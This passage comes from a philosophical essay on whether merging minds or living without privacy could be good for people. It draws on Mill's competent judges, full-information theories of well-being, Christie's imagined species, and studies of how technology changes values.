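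Having Ines's memories is not enough for the collective to endorse the merger on her behalf, though. Pettigrew distinguishes sharing memories and beliefs with another self from sharing its values. The collective might have all of Ines's memories and still value merging in a way she never did. Endorsement is a judgement about what is good, so the collective would also need some connection to her values.

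Suppose Ines's brother promised her never to publish her letters, and after the merger the collective tells him he can. According to Pettigrew, Parfit held that to release someone from a promise, you must be the same person who received it and have a strong psychological connection to that earlier self. On this view, the collective can't release the brother just because it remembers the promise. If it lacks the authority to let him publish her letters, it can hardly have the authority to approve the end of her separate life.

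The collective's opinion would still be valuable, but only as evidence about her life. It might remember, as no biographer could, that Ines was lonelier than she admitted. If it reported this and her old friends agreed, that would count in favour of merging by her own standards.

If the members merge only partly, Ines is still there to ask, but it may be unclear whether the answer is hers. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment called BrainNet, in which three people played a game like Tetris. Two of them could see the screen. A computer read from their brain activity whether they wanted to rotate a block and sent this to the third person through magnetic stimulation of the brain. The third person, who could not see the screen, made the decision and could treat the signals as advice. Lyreskog and colleagues point out that future interfaces might produce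 new desires or intentions in people, and that it might be unclear where these came from.

Suppose Ines has an interface like this with her friend Tom, and both say they want to keep it. Each may have wanted this independently, or Ines may be feeling Tom's desire as if it were her own, in which case counting both votes would count one preference twice. The desire could also come from a computer in the network. Lyreskog and colleagues expect that such computers may add content of their own instead of only passing signals along, and Lyreskog notes in *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us* that participants may not know whether they are working with a person or a computer.

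Ines would have to know whether this particular desire came from elsewhere, not just that some of her desires did. People without interfaces also pick up desires from their friends, but they can usually spend a week away and see what they still want. A permanent connection would take away that opportunity, making her approval harder to interpret even if she were right to approve.

### People born into the arrangement

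People born into a transparent society or a hivemind have no earlier preferences, so the weight w has nothing to apply to. The only preferences left to count are those they formed inside the arrangement.

Bykvist argues, in discussing children not yet conceived, that a person's well-being must ultimately depend on her own preferences, not on those of people who already exist. If so, we can't find out whether someone's great-granddaughter would have a good life in a hivemind by asking people living today whether they like the idea of merging.

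The founders' wishes might still have some claim on their descendants. Pettigrew argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices ought to give some weight to the preferences of those who made them (he calls this the Beneficiary Principle). If one generation gave up its privacy to end corruption, its grandchildren might owe it to that generation to be somewhat reluctant to bring back locked records. But the founders may have hoped that their grandchildren would one day be safe enough to have privacy again. In any case, the principle is about what the grandchildren owe, so it doesn't show that the society is good for them.

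Another approach, based on one of the criteria that Carroll and colleagues consider, is to use the preferences people would have had without the influence. This makes some sense for Bob, who had preferences before the system showed him anything. A child has no preferences independent of her upbringing, because her parents shape her whether they teach her to knock on doors or take the doors away. We also can't always ask what she would have wanted if she had grown up in a different society, because her parents might never have met there, and other children would have existed instead.

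People born into an arrangement can still disagree with their earlier selves, as the kibbutz children did when they had babies. A woman who loved the open rooms of a transparent society at twelve may hate them at thirty. Both preferences developed in the same society, so neither is an outsider's prejudice. She faces the same question as Ines about how to weigh them.

If a complete hivemind grew new brains as parts of itself, none of those brains would ever have belonged to a separate person, so nobody could complain of having lost a life of their own. Someone who still thought it would be better for separate people to exist would need a reason that did not depend on what anyone had wanted before or came to want afterwards.

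## Could judges who know both lives settle it?

Before joining, Ines knows only one of her two possible lives. Ten years later, she has lived both and prefers the second. If experience of both makes someone the better judge, her later judgment should prevail, and she should join.

### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version of this idea in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argues that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, and proposes comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, apart from any feeling that they morally ought to, he counts that one as more desirable. Mill later applies the test to whole "modes of existence", and if the judges disagree, he lets the majority decide. He discounts the opinion of a fool who thinks his own life better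 than that of a dissatisfied Socrates, because the fool has known only his own.

The condition about moral obligation matters in a hivemind because a member might stay only because the others would lose some of their memories if she left. Her staying wouldn't show which life she thinks is better for her.

Mill noticed that people who have enjoyed poetry in their youth often give it up for lower pleasures, which seems to count against his test. He answered that people easily lose the capacity for nobler feelings if they don't use it. Someone who has lost it can no longer enjoy both kinds of pleasure, so she is no longer a competent judge.

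This requirement is sensible but easy to abuse. If Ines says after ten years that evenings alone were overrated, a critic can say that she has lost her capacity for solitude, and her fellow members can reply that the critic never developed a capacity for sharing. Each side could disqualify every judge who disagreed with it. To prevent this, we need some sign of the capacity other than the judge's preference. For example, Ines might describe the pleasure of an evening alone so well that people who love solitude recognise it.

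The kibbutz parents who had grown up in children's houses and then brought their own children home came fairly close to being competent judges, though they had never been children in a family home.

### A collective that everyone recommends

In the television series *Pluribus* (2025), a virus joins nearly everyone on Earth into one contented mind. About a dozen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a novelist who wants to reverse the change. The collective has the memories of everyone who joined, and it assures Carol that being joined is better. On a simple reading of Mill, she loses the argument because billions of people have known both lives and recommend the joined one, while she knows only her own.

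The series is fiction, so it isn't evidence of what merging would be like, but it illustrates what is wrong with the simple reading. The collective has a single will, so its billions of recommendations count as only one. Also, everyone who has lived both lives is now part of the collective. Someone thinking of moving to Rome would want to hear from people who had moved there and returned home, as well as from those who stayed. In the first season, nobody comes back out of the collective to tell Carol how it looks from outside.

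The last episode of that season also shows how remembering something differs from appreciating it. Kusimayu, a young woman who is immune, chooses to join the collective and then walks away from the young goat she has been cuddling. The collective presumably remembers how she felt about the goat, but it no longer feels that way.

A person who left the collective would not be a neutral judge either. She would have to assess as an individual what she had felt as part of a shared mind. She might remember that she had been happy but not why, as people wake from a thrilling dream and can't say what thrilled them. Or she might crave the collective the way users crave Parfit's drug.

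### From experienced judges to informed ones

Actual judges forget things, and they have lived the two lives in a particular order. Many philosophers therefore replace them with an imaginary judge, an improved version of the person whose good is in question. *Full-information accounts* hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed about her options. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, illustrates their appeal with a thirsty man who would stop wanting a drink if he learned that it was poison.

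In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces these accounts to Mill's test. He also quotes Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that the desirable is what a person would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis each developed the idea differently.

Brandt described a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the available information that could affect her desires, and nobody tells her what to value. Something is good if she would still desire it afterwards. A man who dreads merging into a hivemind because he grew up watching the Borg could go over the facts about real hiveminds until his dread faded or turned out to have some other basis.

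Brandt limits the information to logic, publicly accessible evidence and the science of the person's own day, which makes the procedure more realistic. However, *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this debate by the writer Gwern, reports Loeb's objection that this limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on the state of science. If neuroscientists discovered next year that merging damages memory, Brandt's account could imply that merging had been good for the man until they published the finding.

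Railton distinguished what the informed self would want for itself from what it would want for the actual person. On this view, as Shemmer (2011) states it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. A fully informed Ines would not need a cautious trial of merging, because she would already know how it turned out. But she might well want the actual Ines, who doesn't know, to have one.

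Shemmer argues that what a person's informed self could reasonably want her to want depends on what it could reliably convey to her. If the attraction of merging can't be put into words, the informed Ines might know that merging was wonderful and still have no way to give the real Ines a rational desire for it.

Lewis's judge doesn't need to know every truth but must accurately imagine what each option would be like. Ines therefore wouldn't need to know the chemistry of brain interfaces, but she would have to imagine sharing a mind, which L. A. Paul thinks nobody can do before experiencing it. Ines lacks the ability that Lewis's judge has, so she can't simply report what she imagines.

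### Can one mind appreciate both lives?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that such a judge is possible. She asks how anyone could compare a religious life with a secular one, for example, when each would make them a different person with different loves and hates.

Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, uses ice cream to explain the problem. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach keeps the same tastes whichever she eats. But someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Fully appreciating either life requires already being a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to change personality to suit each life, and might have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

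Solitude and merging could well be incompatible in this way. To enjoy solitude, a person may need to like her own half-finished thoughts and not mind that nobody else understands them yet. She may enjoy merging only if she is happy for others to finish those thoughts. If merging removes the trait that let her enjoy solitude, she can know every fact about her old evenings alone and still be unable to see what was good about them.

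Norlin replies that Rosati never demonstrates that the judge is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficulties. This reply has some force, because people can partly appreciate lives that suit very different characters. A good novelist, for example, can write a convincing hermit and a convincing socialite. Rosati's objection therefore varies in strength with the change being judged. It is weak for a transparent society, since many people have lived both in crowded houses and alone and remained much the same. It is much stronger for deep merging, which could change the traits a judge would need.

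Rosati also argues that a person might not care what her informed self wanted. Norlin's example is someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, but if she herself has none, its advice may not motivate her. A man who loves solitude could likewise learn that his informed self would love merging and not care, because he shares none of the concerns behind the advice.

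There are two main answers to this. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu treats a person's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of what motivates her, so her informed self can take them into account. The man's ideal of independence would then affect the advice he got. Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. If Sarch is right, the man's shrug doesn't show that merging would be bad for him. Even then, he would need some reason to think that his informed self was right about merging and had not simply become someone else.

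### Living both lives and forgetting

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that letting a judge live both lives wouldn't fully acquaint her with them either. His best example, which he recalls in his later article, is the first kiss. A judge who has already had many kisses can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like for someone who had never been kissed.

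Judging solitude raises the same problem. Suppose Ines spends five years in the hivemind and then five years alone, remembering everything. Her quiet flat may now feel empty because she misses the other minds. She knows what it is like to live alone after being merged, but not what it would have been like if she had never merged.

Controlled forgetting could remove this difficulty. After Ines leaves the hivemind, engineers block her memories of it, and she lives alone as though she had never joined. At the end they restore the memories, and she compares two lives that were each fresh when she lived them.

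However, Ines would have to compare the two lives with whichever kind of mind she has when she recovers the memories, separate or merged. She could instead rate each life while living it, before the memories return, but the ratings might conflict. Someone would then have to weigh them, and a 9 might not mean the same in both lives.

Murphy (1999) quotes a further worry from Sobel, that giving judges full information removes limitations that do a lot to shape how people value things. Part of the pleasure of a long friendship, for example, is gradually finding out what a friend is like. A judge who had shared the friend's mind from the start might find this merely slow. The judge might also pity anyone confined to a single mind, as we would pity someone who had lost most of his memory. But that pity would be a poor guide to how life felt to someone who had never known anything else.

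Defenders of ideal judges have several replies. According to Gwern's summary, Anton Tupa argues that a judge can assess a life without adopting its viewpoint, and Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Gwern adds that Sobel's argument requires the judge never to make a mistake, and that no moral theory can meet that standard in every conceivable case.

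These replies work if the judge's mistakes are small or random. A bathroom scale that is a kilogram out can still identify the heavier suitcase if the difference is ten kilograms. But a judge who can't appreciate solitude will always err in the same direction, by an unknown amount, and repeating the comparison won't correct that. The forgetting procedure is useful because it removes the effects of order. To check for the effects of standpoint as well, the engineers would have to restore the memories twice, once while Ines was separate and once while she was merged. If she preferred the same life both times, it would be hard to attribute her preference to the state she was in when she compared them.

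### Which ideal judge?

Even if an ideal judge is possible, there may be several, and they may disagree. Velleman pointed out that how the same facts are represented can affect what a person wants. In a hivemind, Ines would never be lonely again, and she would also never be alone again. Both descriptions could refer to the same fact, but if she vividly repeated the first to herself every day, she might end up with a different desire than if she repeated the second. Brandt's procedure doesn't determine which description she should use.

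David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks desires determine what is good should idealise them at all. In a passage Sobel quotes, Enoch compares a person's desires to a watch. We keep the battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. If a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve them first.

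Sobel answers that the more we know about a thing, the more truly our desire is for that thing. If Ines wants to merge because she imagines a permanent dinner party, she wants the dinner party and may not want the hivemind as it really is. He compares the ideal judge to a careful ice-cream taster who rinses her mouth between flavours. The rinsing has a purpose even though only her liking a flavour makes it the right one. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

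Sobel's answer seems right but limited. He accepts that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast, and his own first-kiss example suggests that no judge could perfectly forecast every life. So his reason for consulting an informed Ines is weakest where appreciating the two lives takes different minds. Someone who treats judges' verdicts only as evidence can avoid Enoch's challenge, because she thinks there is a fact about what is good for Ines that judges can get right or wrong. But she then has to explain why one kind of judge is more likely to get it right.

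In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which a very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. If half of humanity would want everyone to merge under those conditions and the other half would not, the AI would have no shared wish to carry out. The condition of having grown up together could also affect the answer, since people who had spent longer together might find merging more attractive.

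In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and says that choosing happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. He would agree with it if he went through the same process, but the same is true of many forms of brainwashing.

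The verdict on merging can depend heavily on the procedure used to reach it. Suppose one procedure makes a thousand copies of Ines, who study the question in separate rooms for years and then vote. Because each copy thinks alone, those who come to love solitude may dominate the result. Another procedure gives Ines full information about how it feels to be a member. She may be able to get this only by sharing the members' experiences, in which case she would be partly merged before deciding whether to merge. The copies might well vote to stay separate, while the partly merged Ines might ask to go further.

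Carlsmith considers three ways to choose between procedures, and each has difficulties here:

- We might look for a procedure that is best whatever the person values. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but Ines could still reach different conclusions depending on the order in which she learned things.
- We might use the procedure that Ines endorses now. But she may be undecided about procedures too, or may favour one that would keep her from ever learning what merging is like.
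- We might use the procedure that an ideal Ines would endorse. This is circular unless we already know which Ines is ideal, and it isn't enough for a procedure to approve of itself. The separate copies could endorse separate thinking just as confidently as the merged Ines endorsed sharing.

Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities. A person can listen to them but still has to decide how far to trust each one. He also allows that the procedures might converge, which would make the ideal selves' advice about merging much more useful.

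### When the judges agree, and when they split

Agreement between judges is strong evidence when they are likely to make different mistakes. Suppose current members would call merging better 95 per cent of the time if it was better for them and, because they are attached to their lives, 85 per cent of the time if it was worse. Former members would do so 70 per cent of the time if it was better and 20 per cent of the time if it was worse. Someone undecided who hears one current member recommend merging should raise her probability that it is better from 50 to only about 53 per cent. If a former member independently agrees, she should raise it to about 80 per cent.

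The evidence would be stronger still if people who were born in the hivemind and later left it also thought life in the hivemind was better, and if all these judges could describe separate life in terms that separate people recognised. It would also help if the judges gave similar reasons. If some praised the hivemind for ending loneliness and others for ending their doubts, they might be recommending different things.

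The conclusion to draw from a disagreement among the judges depends on how they divide. If members prefer merging and those who left prefer separateness, each group may favor its current life out of attachment to it. The rules for leaving and returning would also affect who ended up in each group.

If the judges instead split by temperament, with lonely people preferring to merge and solitary people not, each life may be good for some people. That would support letting people choose and count against a society like the one in *Pluribus*, which merges everyone it can.

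Mill's majority rule would hide this. If 90 lonely people and 10 solitary people tried both lives and judged in line with their temperaments, merging would win 90 to 10. With the numbers reversed, it would lose by the same margin. The result would depend on who took part, so it wouldn't show which life was better for a person who had yet to choose.

Even judges who closely resemble the person will sometimes disagree. A commenter on Gwern's summary suggests that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some the other, the two lives may be incomparable for her, which is different from being equally good. Adding a free holiday to one of two equally good lives would make it the better choice, but if the lives are incomparable, the holiday may leave Ines as undecided as before.

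Judges who disagree about the main question may still agree about particular versions of a society. Carlsmith notes that his possible ideal selves might want very different worlds, but none of the plausible ones would want to spend his life eating bricks. Similarly, supporters and critics of merging might all reject a hivemind in which a few strong-willed members shaped everyone else's desires, even if they never agreed on whether Ines should join a better one.

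## Do present intuitions hold after major technological change?

Ines, her experienced judges and her ideal selves all start from values that people acquired in a world of separate minds. If merging became common, later generations might see her reluctance as we see the view that women are unfit to vote. Danaher and Petersen turn this possibility into an argument for openness, which they treat as a warm-up for their case that merging is desirable:

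If moral norms vary and change dramatically, we should accept that ours might be wrong, and so be willing to consider or try others.

(2) Moral norms do vary and change dramatically.

(3) Individualism, which treats individuals as what matters most morally, is one of the norms that Western societies currently favour.

(4) So we should be willing to consider or experiment with alternatives to individualism.

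### From change to doubt

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Danaher and Petersen give the example of a white man in Europe in the late 1700s, who would probably have endorsed slavery, colonialism and legal torture. Very few people openly defend these practices now.

Premise 1 needs more support, because people may change their moral views without finding a mistake in them. A conqueror may impose new views, or the old ones may become inconvenient. And if people have been finding mistakes, today's views should be more reliable than those of the 1700s. The better reason to doubt today's views is that the man probably felt as sure of his views as we do of ours, and was still badly wrong.

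Past moral errors are a reason to doubt every moral view a little, but not all equally. Reformers who attacked slavery, torture and the legal subjection of women often argued that the victims had lives of their own, which nobody was entitled to use for other people's purposes. Independence movements fit this pattern less well, since they often spoke for nations rather than individuals. Still, much of the moral correction in Danaher and Petersen's own examples came from individualist arguments. Individualism may still be wrong, but the errors it helped correct are a poor reason to dismiss it.

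Premise 1 also makes little distinction between considering an alternative and experimenting with it. Suppose a woman thinks complete merging has a 10 per cent chance of making her life better by 50 units and a 90 per cent chance of making it worse by 20. On average she would lose 13 units, so she should decline, however open-minded she is. If she could first find out which was true through a reversible trial that set her back 1 unit, she would gain 4 units on average, because she would merge only if it made her life better. Openness therefore supports reversible experiments much more strongly than irreversible ones.

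Being open to alternatives also doesn't favour any particular one. By the same premises, we should consider a society of hermits who think friendship is a weakness. Danaher and Petersen agree that we need some standards, and propose using principles with deep cultural roots, such as the value of intimacy, impartiality and meaning. We would then adjust our principles and judgements until they fit together, a state philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. But intimacy and meaning are present values too, so we need some reason to think they are more secure than individualism before we judge it by them.

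### Is individualism recent and local?

Danaher and Petersen look for that reason in history. They cite J. B. Schneewind's *The Invention of Autonomy* (1998), which describes how the Western commitment to the moral importance of the individual developed over several centuries. They also cite Larry Siedentop's *Inventing the Individual* for the claim that early Greek societies put the family and the state first. Nationalists and communitarians still put the group first, and many Buddhists deny that there is a self of the kind Western individualists assume.

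Individualism may well be older than many of the values people hold today, though how old depends on what one counts as its start. Siedentop himself traces it to early Christians, who offered salvation to each soul whatever its family or rank, and to medieval church lawyers. The anthropologist Alan Macfarlane argued in *The Origins of English Individualism* (1978) that ordinary English people were already buying and selling land as individuals in the thirteenth century, but other historians have disputed his evidence.

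How culturally specific the attachment to privacy and individuality looks depends on how one defines them. Few societies have held that individuals come before their families, but wanting some control over one's own affairs seems to be much more widespread. The psychologist Irwin Altman (1977) reviewed accounts of many cultures and concluded that people everywhere regulate who has access to them, though by different means. Where walls are thin, they may rely on silence, manners or a walk in the forest.

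A bigger problem with the historical argument is that all these societies consisted of separate people. Homer's Greeks cared greatly about family and city, but the *Iliad* begins with Achilles refusing to fight because Agamemnon has insulted him. Buddhists who deny a lasting self still expect a person's deeds to affect that person's later lives, not a neighbour's. History gives good evidence that people can live with much less individualism as a doctrine, but hardly any about living without individuality, because no society has tried it.

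### Is a merged society too strange to judge?

Tim Christie (2009) used two imaginary species to argue that separateness matters morally. Danaher's blog post *Morality and the Separateness of Persons* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) describes both.

The "mergers" look human, but when two unattached mergers come close, their hands fuse for three or four years. Both feel a tickle or a cut in the shared hand, though each keeps their own desires. A merger who promises to help a neighbour move house needs their partner to agree, and nobody can imprison one of a pair without confining the other. The "collective" have separate bodies but one mind, so a memory or a pain belongs to all of them. Christie thought their morality would be so different from ours that it is hard to imagine.

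Christie was replying to Parfit, who thought that separateness was too shallow a fact to matter much morally. Christie argued that separateness must matter because morality would change so much without it. But separateness might matter only because of its consequences in our present circumstances. Similarly, if falls could not hurt anyone, we would drop many rules about ladders and railings, but it wouldn't follow that gravity matters in its own right. Danaher, who has a related doubt, thinks Parfit could reply that whatever is truly significant stays the same in every possible world, in which case having to revise morality so much would count against the significance of separateness.

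Danaher and Petersen consider whether Christie's thought experiment instead gives us reason to think that a hivemind is too remote for us to assess. This seems partly right. Our rules about promises, punishment and consent assume separate parties, so we could not simply apply them to the collective. But pain would presumably still be bad, and someone who learned that the collective was in constant agony could judge that something was wrong. She would find it harder to judge whether its lack of separate lives was itself a loss.

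Danaher also suspects that most descriptions of a collective leave some individuality in place, because a single thinker would have nobody to share with. He thinks this remaining individuality may be what makes the Borg so frightening. If so, horror at the Borg is horror at being a person trapped inside a larger mind, and it is better evidence about partial merging than about complete merging.

In reply to the worry about remoteness, Danaher and Petersen point out that people could approach a hivemind gradually. People already share photographs and passing thoughts, and a grandmother might one day watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes. They argue that the values people favour now might justify each step, even if the last one leads somewhere radically different.

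This depends on what "at present" means. If every step satisfies the values people started with, those people could also approve of the destination, given a full enough description. But if each step satisfies only the values that the previous step produced, the series is like Ines's fifty small steps and could end almost anywhere.

### How technology changes values

Danaher calls the systematic study of the values future societies might hold *axiological futurism*. Doing it well requires knowing how technology changes people's values. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) describe six ways this happens. They study what people believe and do, and take no position on whether moral truth itself changes. The last column of the table applies each mechanism to privacy or individuality.

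| What technology changes | Example from Danaher and Sætra | Possible effect on privacy or individuality |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Ventilators can keep a body alive after brain death, which raised new questions about organ donation | Once people can merge, staying separate becomes a choice they may have to defend |
| Costs of a decision | Contraception made sex outside marriage less risky | Camera phones make it riskier to break a strict community's rules |
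| Available relationships | People can befriend distant strangers, and perhaps robots | People might become close by sharing sensations before they ever meet |
| Expectations within relationships | Email led employers to expect prompt replies | A husband who switches off a shared feeling may have to explain why |
| Balance of power | Online prices helped car buyers bargain with salespeople | Open records help most those who are best at searching them |
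| Perception | Ultrasound led parents to see a foetus as a possible patient | People who use linked minds may start to see a person as part of a network |

Danaher and Sætra's contraception example shows how one of these mechanisms works:

1. Without contraception, the risk of an unwanted pregnancy can be 85 per cent a year or more. This is one reason, though not the only one, why many societies condemned sex outside marriage.
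2. Effective contraception reduces the risk to less than 5 per cent.
3. The pleasure and intimacy are as valuable as before, but the main cost has fallen, so more unmarried people decide that sex is worth the risk.
4. As the practice spreads, people stop finding it shameful. Even where religious leaders still condemn it, most people ignore them.
5. Some couples use no contraception, or it fails, so more children are born outside marriage. The economist Marina Adshade, whom Danaher and Sætra cite, argues that this made such births seem normal and reduced the stigma attached to them too.

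The first three steps need only a change of circumstance. A mother who warned her daughter against sex purely because of the risk of pregnancy could stop worrying without changing her values. The fifth step looks more like a change of value, because contraception did not make an unplanned birth any less of a burden. Something similar could happen with merging. People might accept a brain link at first because they could switch it off, then get used to shared feelings, and finally stop minding the idea of an irreversible merger, even though the safety of the first link would not make that merger any safer.

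*Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* identifies several mechanisms in four historical episodes of radical moral change in which technology played a notable part. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that a technology's moral effects also depend on the concepts people use to think about it, such as "brain death" or "reproductive autonomy".

New technology can change what people mean by privacy. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display that Google began selling to testers in 2013. They describe how people worked out new meanings of privacy in these discussions. They start from a dilemma posed by David Collingridge: while a technology is new, people can still change it but can't foresee its effects, and by the time they know the effects,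 it is hard to change. Kudina and Verbeek add that the technology may meanwhile change the values by which people judge those effects.

A man might assume he gives up his privacy when he sits in a café. When another customer comes in wearing camera glasses, he may realise that he minds being recorded, though he never minded being seen. The glasses have then helped him notice something he already valued. But if he later comes to think that privacy only means knowing when a camera is on, his idea of privacy has narrowed. A survey might still find that he values privacy as much as before, because he gives the same answer while meaning something different by "privacy".

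Kudina and Verbeek suggest anticipating change modestly, by paying attention to new meanings as people form them. Forecasts of what people will want in a hundred years are much less reliable.

### A forecast from 1905

In *A Modern Utopia*, Wells suggested that the desire for privacy was exceptionally strong in his own time, had been weaker in the past and might weaken again. He thought people wanted privacy largely because they lived among crowds of strangers who disapproved of their habits. With better manners and more sympathy, they would need less of it, though he did not expect them to become more alike. His utopia also has a central index near Paris that records who everyone is and where they are. He thought people would object to it mainly because they were used to assuming that governments are bad.

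In some respects the opposite happened. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights included protection against arbitrary interference with privacy in 1948, and many countries have since passed data protection laws. In the United States, the share of households with only one person rose from about 8 per cent in 1940 to about 28 per cent in 2020. Later marriage and longer widowhood explain some of that increase, but many people also chose to live alone once they could afford to. Meanwhile companies and governments collected more information than Wells's index could have held, and some people responded by hiding more, as the early Facebook members did.

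Wells expected greater tolerance to remove the need for secrecy, and for some secrets it did. In 1905 an Englishman could go to prison if his love letters to another man became public, whereas today he might post their wedding photographs online. But people still want privacy more widely, partly because being observed now has more serious consequences. A camera can keep for decades what a neighbour looking over a garden wall would probably forget.

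Wells's forecast hasn't been properly tested, because the universal good manners he imagined never arrived, and a single forecast is weak evidence anyway. Still, Wells foresaw the index better than he foresaw how people would feel about it. People who predict today that our descendants won't miss privacy could easily make the same mistake.

### The same doubt applies to the future

Even if our descendants didn't miss privacy, they would have grown up with cameras, just as we grew up with doors and curtains. If upbringing discredits our view of privacy, it discredits theirs too. The reversal tests can help detect status quo bias in us, but finding it would not make our descendants better judges.

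Neither view is worthless just because people learned it from their surroundings. People learn arithmetic at school, too, but a child can check a sum by counting. A generation that accepts whatever technology it grows up with hasn't checked its view in a similar way.

So we need a way to distinguish moral learning, in which people's views improve, from drift, in which they merely change. People show signs of learning when they have discovered relevant facts, removed an inconsistency in their views, or listened to the people the change affects.

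### Two tests of the criteria

The abolition of slavery meets all three criteria. The British campaigner Thomas Clarkson used ships' records to show that the slave trade killed large numbers of sailors, although its defenders called it a good training ground for them. A plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, published in 1788, showed how tightly traders packed the people they carried. Critics pointed out that American revolutionaries who declared all men equal also owned slaves. Olaudah Equiano and Frederick Douglass published accounts of their own enslavement.

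Removing an inconsistency is not enough, because people can do it by giving up the wrong belief. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian who defended slavery in the 1850s, saw the conflict between slavery and equality as clearly as the abolitionists did, and rejected equality. His position was more consistent than many slaveholders', but he could hold it only by ignoring what enslaved people said about their own lives.

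Including the people affected also has limits. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that past wrongs were often not obvious even to the people who suffered them. Many enslaved people clearly knew they were being wronged, since they escaped and rebelled, but some women accepted laws that subjected them to their husbands. Protest by the people affected is strong evidence of a wrong, but a lack of protest is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

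Historians also disagree about why abolition succeeded. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery largely because it was becoming less profitable, while Seymour Drescher replied that slavery was still profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade. Even if Williams was right, self-interest would explain only why many people were willing to listen, and the facts, arguments and testimony would still support the conclusion they reached.

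Suppose that by 2060 most people no longer mind if strangers can read their medical records. Suppose also that they found that employers almost never misuse the records, noticed that they wanted to see politicians' records while hiding their own, and settled on one rule for everybody. If they had also consulted the people with most to lose, such as patients with stigmatised illnesses and women hiding from violent former husbands, the change would look like learning.

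People could come to accept losing privacy without learning anything new about the risks, because companies had made sharing the default or because nobody under forty remembered anything else. A woman in hiding might have had no say in the change. Judges in privacy cases have recognised that expectations of privacy can fall simply because surveillance spreads. Much of today's acceptance of data collection resembles this more than informed acceptance, since many users say they don't understand what companies do with their information.

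With a complete hivemind, the third criterion is the hardest to meet. A society could record what people thought before they merged, but it could not ask them afterwards whether their objections had been answered.

### Good futures that would shock us

A change that counts as learning may still horrify people who have not been through it. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects a good future to disturb us in the same way, because it will be better by standards we are not yet used to.

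He also warns that it is a non sequitur to argue that an idea is right because it shocks people. Most possible changes make things worse, so most of the futures that would frighten us would be bad. Suppose that only 1 in 100 radical changes to society would be an improvement, and that 90 per cent of the improvements and 80 per cent of the other changes would shock us. If we learn only that a change is shocking, the chance that it is an improvement rises from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. The fact that Franklin would have been horrified by us therefore gives almost no support to a defender of the hivemind.

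Yudkowsky also tried writing a story about a better world in which he would feel out of place. He added any arguably good idea that offended him. In this world, for example, people don't discuss science in public, because that would spoil the pleasure of discovery, just as revealing the ending spoils a film. He had always thought of science as public knowledge. But the more he imagined this world, the more it attracted him, until he began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea.

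Yudkowsky had changed his mind, at least partly, just by thinking about the idea. Other people can assess his reason, which is that textbooks may take some of the fun out of science. But a patient whose doctor has to rediscover penicillin would also have reason to object. A vivid description of a hivemind might win readers over in the same way, by making its pleasures easy to imagine and leaving out the people who would be worse off. Yudkowsky suspects that it is unwise to picture a better future in too much detail.

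### Hidden flaws in a happy society

People might also fail to be shocked when they should be. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and at peace. They argue that this society could still have a grave moral flaw that its inhabitants never notice. It might mistreat digital minds, for instance, or ban some of the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. Its inhabitants might even have engineered themselves and their children to be satisfied with much less than they could have had.

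A single flaw could matter so much partly because a society's value may be more like a product than a sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a simple model in which several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each score between 0 and 1, and the society's value is the scores multiplied together. With five factors and every score equally likely, the average score is 0.5, but the average value is about 0.03.

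Suppose a hivemind scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth, individuality. Its average score is high, at 0.74, but the product of its scores is less than 0.07. So whether its members have lost a great deal depends on whether individuality multiplies the value of everything else or just adds to it. Multiplication seems too harsh for privacy, since a friendship or a cure for a disease would still be worth a lot in a society without privacy. It is more plausible for individuality, at least if the members end up so alike that they are in effect copies of one happy person.

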